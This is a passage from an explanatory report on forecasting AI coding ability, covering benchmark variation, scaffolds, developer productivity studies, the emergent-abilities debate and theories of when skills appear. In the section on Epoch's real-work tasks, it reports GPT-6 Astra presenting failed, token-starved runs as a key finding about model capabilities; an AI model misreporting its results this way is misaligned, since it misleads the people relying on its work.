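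Larger differences between models are more consistent across tests. Frontier models do well on all three Django tests, and stronger models usually beat weaker ones from the same company. Their relative performance still varies by task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score within two points of each other on generation and completion, but on repair GPT-5 scores 79.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 61.0%.

The tuned models are the more worrying case for prediction. Suppose a company forecasts that its next model will reach 40% on SWE-bench Verified, and the model does so because the company trained it on similar issues. The forecast is correct, but the model may be no better than its predecessor at completing or repairing a method.

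### Real work and real developers

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, where 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

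In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A forecaster who had correctly predicted which models would lead the index would still not have known whether Epoch could delegate the work to them.

Much of this work isn't software development, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. The failures can still be relevant to programmers. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A test that checked only whether the code ran would have missed this mistake.

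No model met the standard, also partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An evaluation that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look unready.

Studies of working developers measure whether people get more done with these models. METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers were slower when they used them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the loss of productivity as 19%. The result surprised METR and other experts, because the best models at that time could complete 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers it slightly less surprising given that a patch can pass the tests and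 still not satisfy maintainers. A developer has to spend time reading and fixing such a patch.

Observational studies that run into 2026 find gains. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests with AI. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company announced the goal, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

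The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence that the extra code was sound. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues point out that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that nobody randomly assigned developers to use AI.

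Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but total use of new apps did not.

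The study explains the shrinking gains with a model in which people still have to do part of the work at each stage. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where AI output A and human effort H count equally (a simplification of their model), this gives

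$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where Y is the output of the stage. The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of A raises it only to 1.26. Past a certain point, more code just waits for someone to review it, combine it with other work and decide whether to release it.

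A 30% rise in releases is poor evidence about the network's ability to write code, because a much better network could raise releases by nearly the same amount if people reviewed code no faster. These studies also can't measure software quality directly, and they leave out most software that companies build for internal use. They do show why even an accurate forecast of a coding score isn't enough to predict how much finished software people will produce.

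### What a failed test shows

A failed test does not prove that the network lacks the ability, because the prompt, the tools, the time limit or the format of the answer may have caused the failure.

Shibaev and colleagues gave SWE-agent-LM-32B the generation test inside a scaffold, where the model received the path to a file and had to open the file, write the missing method and submit it. The model solved 39.6% of the tasks with a limit of ten steps and 63.5% with a limit of 75. The same network scored about 24 points higher because it had enough steps to finish more of the tasks. When it received the file directly, without a scaffold, it solved 66.6%.

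Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored zero on 359 methods in the ten-step scaffold and 52.9% without the scaffold. The zero is strong evidence that the model's success rate in the scaffold is below about 1%, but anyone who had run only that test would have been misled about whether the model could write Django methods.

The choice of scaffold can even change which model performs better. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, from UA.News, describes an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Coding agents depend on scaffolds in the same way, although the tasks in this evaluation were not coding tasks.

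Researchers can also bring out an ability with further training, but it is then hard to tell whether the model already had it. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scores 24.5% in the ten-step scaffold, where the original scores zero. Since the original could already write more than half of the methods when it received the file directly, the training probably taught it mainly to use the tools. If an ability doesn't appear in any set-up before the extra training, researchers can't check in this way whether the model already had it.

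A network's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when people have tried more set-ups, allowed more steps and attempted some further training. The evidence is never conclusive, because someone may later find a method that lets the same network succeed without changing its parameters. A forecast that a network will score below 50% on a coding test therefore has to specify the tools and the step limit. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, scored below 50% on the generation test with a limit of ten steps, but at least 50% with a limit of 75.

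## Sudden gains with scale and the dispute over measurement

Amodei's comparison with the weather had already appeared in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper he co-wrote at Anthropic. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued there that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves.

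They gave three examples from published results. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models stayed under 30% up to 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. In the last example, programming, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when Google's models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

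The programming example is the least dramatic, and the pass rates of the Codex models rose smoothly on a similar test. The other two examples have large gaps between model sizes. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how abruptly addition improved over that range.

### BIG-bench and the list of emergent abilities

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks written by 450 authors, let researchers look for jumps more systematically. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports that performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that mostly needed knowledge or memorisation, but jumped at particular model sizes on tasks with several steps or brittle metrics.

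BIG-bench came with a formula for how abrupt an improvement is:

$$E = \frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

Here the y values are the scores of successively larger models, and E is negative if the best score comes before the worst. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so E is 8.5. The survey also notes that BIG-bench's creators saw abrupt leaps disappear when they used metrics that gave partial credit, so the main objection to sudden abilities dates back to the benchmark itself.

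Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody would have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, whose scores stay near random until some critical size. They also counted techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that help only large models. These are some of the sizes at which scores rose or a technique began to help:

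| Task or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written working for 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Written reasoning for maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
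| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

None of these tasks involves writing software. The size a model needs to beat chance on a task also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data, which included more code, may be one reason.

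Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how experts can misjudge what a larger model will do. When GPT-3 failed at the benchmark, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM, which Google later trained with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, scored above chance.

### What happens when every token must be right

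Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−ℓ). If an answer has T tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

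$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-T\,\ell(N)}$$

A metric that counts wrong tokens instead gives about T(1 − e^(−ℓ)), which changes much more gently.

For a program of 100 tokens, the numbers are:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

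Raising per-token accuracy from 95% to 99% makes a 100-token program about sixty times as likely to work. At 90%, only about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, so a model would almost certainly score zero on a test with 164 problems and one attempt at each. At 99%, a 1,000-token program would succeed only 0.004% of the time, so the ability to write long programs would seem to arrive later than the ability to write short ones.

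Real code allows more variation than this example, because tests accept many different programs and a different variable name usually does no harm. Errors are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has misunderstood the task will get many tokens wrong together. But the example shows that a small improvement in Google's models may explain why their success rate rose from 6% to 13%. For 100-token programs, per-token accuracy would have to rise only from 97.2% to 98.0%.

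Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

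They then looked at BIG-bench, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-labelled list. On one, a model scores a point if it puts the most probability on the right option, and on the other, it scores only if its answer matches the target exactly. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, for example by counting only the images that a network reconstructed with an error below a cut-off.

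The image experiments prove that a strict metric can create a jump, but they don't show whether strict metrics created the jumps in language models. The 92% figure would be more informative if we knew how often researchers used each metric, since two very popular metrics would account for most emergent abilities whether or not they caused the jumps. The paper states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

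### How much the metric explains

The formula also implies that a strict metric is not enough to produce a sharp jump. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = T\,\ell(N)$$

so when two models do the same task, the ratio of their values of −ln(accuracy) is the ratio of their losses on it, however long the answer is. For GPT-3's three-digit additions, 8% accuracy gives 2.53 and 80% gives 0.22. The loss on the answers must therefore have fallen about elevenfold while the model grew 13.5-fold. Under the scaling law that Chen and colleagues fitted to Codex, the same growth would cut the loss on code by only 29%.

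If the formula is roughly right, GPT-3's loss on addition fell far faster than losses on broad collections of text or code usually do. The strict metric made the improvement look even more sudden, but a forecaster would still have needed to know that the loss on addition was about to fall so quickly, and the overall loss curve doesn't show that. Theories of learning would have to explain why one skill improves so much faster than the average.

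HumanEval is just as strict, yet −ln(pass rate) fell only from 3.9 to 1.2 between the smallest and largest Codex models, a factor of about three for a thousandfold increase in size. This is only a rough check, because it treats an average over many problems as if it were a single problem. Averaging probably helped to smooth the curve, because models learn to solve easy problems at smaller sizes than hard ones. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that combining easy and hard groups of questions can also create an apparent threshold, even when each group improves more smoothly.

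### A program has to work

One objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that partial credit measures the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. In code, writing `<=` instead of `<` can make a program read past the end of a list and crash. A program that is almost entirely correct may still be useless to someone who needs it to work, so the pass/fail threshold is part of the task.

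This is right about what users care about, and it means that a gradual change inside a model can make the model useful quite suddenly. But someone who knew the per-token curve and the length of the program could still have predicted the jump, by calculating the success rate at every size in the table above.

Because of the threshold, a small error in forecasting per-token accuracy, which is easier to predict, becomes a large error in forecasting the success rate. For a 1,000-token program, a forecaster who expects 99.9% accuracy per token predicts a success rate of 37%. If the true per-token accuracy is 99.8%, the success rate is 13.5%, so the forecast is nearly three times too high.

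Coding agents don't fit the formula well, because they can run a program, see that it fails and fix the mistake. An early error then slows the agent down but may do no lasting damage. Success still depends on passing all the tests at the end, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how hard that is.

### Curves that look smooth afterwards

A smooth curve is useful for prediction only if someone can draw it before the large model is trained. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even at sizes where the ordinary scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise. To do that, they would have needed a rule for converting loss on a task into a score.

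Schaeffer and colleagues supplied such a rule for arithmetic, but only after all the GPT-3 models were available, and they did not use it to forecast an untested model. The models they used also leave a 26-fold gap in size, between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where the interesting change happens. Berti and colleagues complain that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit by eye, and that their logarithmic axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The first complaint is fair, but the second is weaker because a logarithmic axis is the natural way to test whether accuracy falls geometrically.

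The finding about extra test questions is more useful to forecasters. If small models succeed very rarely, researchers can measure their success rates by sampling many attempts, then extrapolate to larger models. Code suits this approach because a computer can run the tests on thousands of attempts at little expense.

### Thresholds in the loss

Some sudden gains remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so at a given loss, a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one.

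On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school maths problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. This looks more like a bend in the curve than a sudden jump. The flat scores before the bend don't show where it will come, so ordinary extrapolation is possible only after it.

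The bend remained when Du and colleagues scored the two exams with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the bend, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting any better at answering the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model's answers depend on the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models, and Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest of those models did better than uniform guessing.

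A forecaster can't apply the figure of 2.2 directly to another network, because loss depends on the training text and on how the text is divided into tokens. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe a later study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on other tasks.

None of the 12 tasks was programming, so whether coding has a similar threshold remains open. The Codex results give some reason to doubt that writing short functions has a sharp threshold, since even the smallest model solved a few HumanEval problems.

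Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to Berti and colleagues' survey, Gu and colleagues find sharp transitions in how many facts a model memorises, even when they measure loss. Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and find no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But those models' training varied widely, and sharp transitions at different sizes could look like a gradual rise when the models are analysed together.

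### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most scaling curves use one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers repeated each run with a different random seed. The seed is the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

Researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. Someone who trained a single network at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a fairly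 smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

The two groups of runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No network with fewer layers learned to handle the longer numbers, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three, although most runs still failed.

Fully training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news mixed with exam questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero and others reached 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably scored around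 chance or better on the same mixture.

The runs near zero had failed to produce answers in the required multiple-choice format, so the split was due largely to learning the format and less to knowledge of the subjects. The networks were small, none of the tasks was coding, and larger networks succeeded more reliably, so these results don't show that two identical training runs of a frontier model could produce one model that programs very well and one that can't program.

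The effect of luck on a coding benchmark score would depend on how many separate skills the benchmark tests. Suppose the problems divide equally among 100 skills, and each training run has an independent one-half chance of acquiring each skill. The scores would then have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs. With only 10 skills, it would be 16 points. A forecast of the average score over many kinds of problems can therefore be fairly precise even if nobody can predict whether the network will learn any particular skill. When runs split into successful and unsuccessful groups, a forecast has to give both the chance of success and the score a successful run would reach.

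### Which meanings of "emergent" imply unpredictability

Part of the dispute comes from people using the word "emergent" to mean different things. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports several meanings that Rogers and Luccioni found in the literature, including abilities that nobody explicitly trained for and abilities learned from the pre-training data. Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter meaning, taken from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, that requires evidence of a simpler internal mechanism explaining the behaviour.

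| An ability is emergent if | Does this imply that it was unpredictable? |
|---|---|
| smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (Wei and colleagues) | No |
| extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it (Wei and colleagues) | Yes, by that method |
| it appears sharply, at an unforeseeable size (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Yes |
| models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it (Du and colleagues) | No |
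| nobody explicitly trained the model for it | No |
| the model learned it from its pre-training data | No |
| a simpler internal mechanism explains it | No |

Wei and colleagues infer the second meaning in the table from the first with the word "thus", but the second does not necessarily follow. Even if all the small models score zero, their loss on correct answers, or their rare successes over thousands of attempts, may still show that larger models will have the ability. Du and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own definition, and it has the same problem.

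Programming ability can be emergent in one sense but not another. GPT-3's ability to write Python was emergent in that nobody had trained it specifically for that, but Codex's scores rose smoothly, so they were not emergent in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense.

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt together. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that seems to lack an ability when given one attempt (pass@1) may already show it when given 100 (pass@100). For example, a model that gets each token of a 100-token program right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of success with one attempt, but about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

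## Theories of when a particular ability appears

GPT-3's loss on three-digit addition fell about elevenfold over a range of model sizes where the loss on ordinary code would fall by less than a third. A theory of when abilities appear has to be consistent with both the steep drop and the gradual one. To be useful for forecasting, it should also let someone calculate, before training, how large a network must be to acquire a particular programming skill.

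### Skills learned in order of use

The quantization model, from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explains smooth loss as the sum of many small jumps. It has three assumptions:

1. Predicting text breaks down into separate skills and facts, called quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
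3. The frequency with which quanta help to predict text follows a power law, so a few help constantly and most help very rarely.

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. The share of tokens that the k-th quantum helps to predict is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α sets how quickly use falls off, and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. On those tokens, the loss is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta therefore has an average loss of

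$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum runs over the quanta the network still lacks. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models. With that value, going from 10 million quanta to 100 million takes 90 million separate steps, which together cut the reducible loss by only 17%.

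Now take a rare coding skill, such as closing a database connection when a function stops early because of an error. In the model, a network learns a quantum once the training data contain enough examples of it, so with D tokens of data and a threshold of τ examples, the condition is

$$D\,p_k \ge \tau$$

If a programming skill helps predict one token in a billion and the network needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the network learns the skill after one trillion tokens (1,000 / 10⁻⁹). If this cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by two billionths, which is too little to see on a loss curve, but a test of that skill alone would show a sudden jump. If the designers doubled the share of code in the data, the network would need only half a trillion tokens.

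Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast abilities by estimating how often a skill would help prediction in the training data. However, both p and τ are guesses. A search for code that closes connections would find some useful examples, but the network might also learn from examples that look quite different. Michaud and colleagues give no value of τ for a real programming skill. If the estimate of either number is off by a factor of three, the ratio of τ to p is too, and the trillion could really be 330 billion or 3 trillion. Repeated data shouldn't count toward that total. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the model to networks that run short of new text, assumes that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

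Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The total loss fell as a power law, while the networks learned individual puzzles suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure.

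The evidence that language has this structure is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues followed single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped all at once, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. This fits the model if most tokens depend on many quanta, though they admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into candidate skills by grouping those that would change the network's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the model predicts −1.08. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size on loss well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

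Passing even a short coding test probably requires many quanta. The score jumps if they lie close together in the order and rises gradually if they are far apart. Someone forecasting the score would need to know which quanta it depends on and how rare each is.

### Predicting the order and predicting the date

The quantization model treats skills as independent, although some build on others. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models learn skills in the same order. They used 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 that chain simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each of several open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task.

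The models learned the tasks in similar orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. It was 0.87 between Crystal, which was trained mostly on code, and Amber, a model of the same size trained mostly on ordinary language. In 54 of 76 comparisons between a combined task and its parts, the models learned the combined task no earlier than any of its parts, as expected. They learned it before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three.

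The dates varied much more from model to model. A developer could still infer from a stable order that one skill is likely to follow another. But none of the 91 tasks involves writing a program, so the order does not yet include any programming skills.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks without using the models' scores on those tasks. On average, the predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation in each model's curves. The method is useful for reconstructing how a model learned something, but it can't be used before training. It compares a model's internal activity on different tasks, using only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task. It also predicts accuracy at each point in training from the measured accuracy on other tasks at the same point.

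### Combinations of skills

Most programming tasks need several skills at once, and there are too many combinations of skills for the training data to include them all. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, show how a model could still become competent at most of these combinations. They assume that understanding each piece of text takes a fixed number of skills drawn at random, and that a model's errors on questions about the text closely track its reducible loss.

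The central argument takes only a little arithmetic:

1. A model has an average loss of 0.05 on the questions. If a loss of at least 0.5 counts as a mistake, the model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the pieces of text.
2. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the reducible loss, so the larger model makes mistakes on at most 5% of the pieces.
3. Join the pieces in random pairs. At most 10% of these pairs contain a mistake.
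4. Each joined pair needs twice as many skills, which can be regarded as the original number of random pairs of skills. Whatever the theory guaranteed for single skills in the smaller model, it now guarantees for pairs of skills in the larger one.

Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third such increase extends it to sets of eight. There are 10³² ordered ways to choose eight skills from 10,000 basic ones, so even ten trillion tokens of training data would contain almost none of them.

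Suppose a model is competent at most single programming skills, such as parsing a date or retrying a failed request. Under this theory, a model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much data should be about as competent at most sets of four skills. Training it would take about 10,000 times the compute, because compute grows roughly with the product of model size and data. Real models may improve faster, since the theory gives only a lower bound on improvement.

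The theory can't be used to predict which sets of four skills the model will handle. It also treats code as one cluster within a larger body of text, and Arora and Goyal say that it can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster. Their evidence that models combine skills consists mainly of a few illustrative conversations with chatbots. A related paper, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), assumes that models build advanced skills from simpler ones and concludes that combined skills arrive abruptly. Both theories make reasonable assumptions about how skills combine, yet they disagree even about the shape of the curve.

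### When every step must succeed, and when one circuit is enough

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, worked directly with success rates. If the loss on every token falls as a power law at the same rate, Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact answers gives a model with N parameters a success probability of

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

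where c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice gives

$$F(N) = \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

which is a straight line when plotted against ln N. F goes down as the success rate goes up, so a steeper downward line means faster improvement. If the line stays straight, a forecaster can measure small models and extend it. Hu and colleagues found nearly straight lines in their coding experiments. They also proved two theorems about how the line can bend.

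The first theorem concerns tasks with several steps that must all succeed. Each step follows its own straight line, but the line for the whole task bends so that progress slows. For example, if one step has a success rate of e^(−8/N) and another has a success rate of e^(−1/N^0.25), where N is model size and the smallest model has N = 1, the whole task succeeds 0.012% of the time at size 1 and 26% at size 10. A straight line through those two results predicts 81% at size 100, but the true figure is 67%. The first step produces most of the early gain because it improves quickly, and the slower step then limits further progress.

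The raw score still rises sharply between sizes 1 and 10, but the transformed curve never accelerates. Applying the theorem to a real task also requires knowing the steps in that task. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, points out that people often can't break a complex task into simpler predictable parts until they have solved it.

Forecasting is much harder under the second theorem, which applies when a network contains several circuits (groups of internal calculations) and any one of them can solve the task. The proof sets the success rate equal to that of the best circuit, although Hu and colleagues call this "majority voting". The transformed curve follows whichever circuit's line is lowest, so it can bend downwards, which means progress can speed up.

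In this invented example, circuit A uses crude patterns and has a success rate of e^(−5/N^0.1). Circuit B uses a general method and has a success rate of e^(−500/N).

| Model size | Circuit A | Circuit B | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | about 0 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | about 0 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 61% | 61% |

Once transformed, the first three scores lie exactly on a straight line that predicts 8% for the largest model, and a forecaster would have no reason to doubt that prediction. The scores depend only on circuit A until circuit B overtakes it, so they contain no information about how good B will become. Drawing more samples from the small models doesn't solve this, because at size 10 circuit B would succeed about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts.

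Hu and colleagues tested the idea on eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting dates in a strange format. On five of them, progress accelerated as the models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. A formula with two circuits fitted these curves better than a straight line, but this is weak evidence because the formula has four constants instead of two and there were only seven model sizes. They didn't look for the circuits inside the networks, and they describe their validation as superficial. The theorem shows how a coding forecast could go wrong, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a second circuit is about to form.

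### Curves with breaks

One response is to use a formula that allows the slope to change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one that astrophysicists use. With a single break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here y is a measure of error, a is its floor, and x is the model size, amount of data or compute. The break is at x = d. Well below it, the bracket is close to 1, and y − a falls with slope c₀ on a log-log plot. Well above it, the slope is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharp the break is, and multiplying by more brackets adds more breaks.

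The formula assumes very little about why abilities appear, but it extrapolates well. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas by fitting each to published results at smaller scales and checking its predictions at larger ones. It was the most accurate of the five on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. It also extrapolated some results on programming.

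These successes usually depended on data from around the break. In one experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount of training data. The break came at about 415 training examples, where the error began to fall much faster. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included networks trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data from almost exactly where the break was.

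In the formula, a sharp break can have almost no effect on error at smaller scales. With f = 0.1 (a sharp break) and c₁ = 2 (a large change in slope), the bracketed term lowers the reducible error by only 0.02% at half the break's scale, which random variation between training runs would easily hide. At twice the break's scale, it lowers the error by 75%. Caballero and colleagues know of no way to extrapolate a programming ability past a sharp break that lies beyond the largest small model.

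A forecaster could report this uncertainty as a range of possible outcomes. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods fit a single curve and give no such range, and proposes a Bayesian method that gives one. But when the data show no sign of a break in the trend, the estimated probability of a later break depends mainly on the method's assumptions.

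### Progress inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of an ability before it affects the score. The clearest example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. Grokking occurs while a single network is being trained, whereas most scaling curves compare networks of different sizes.

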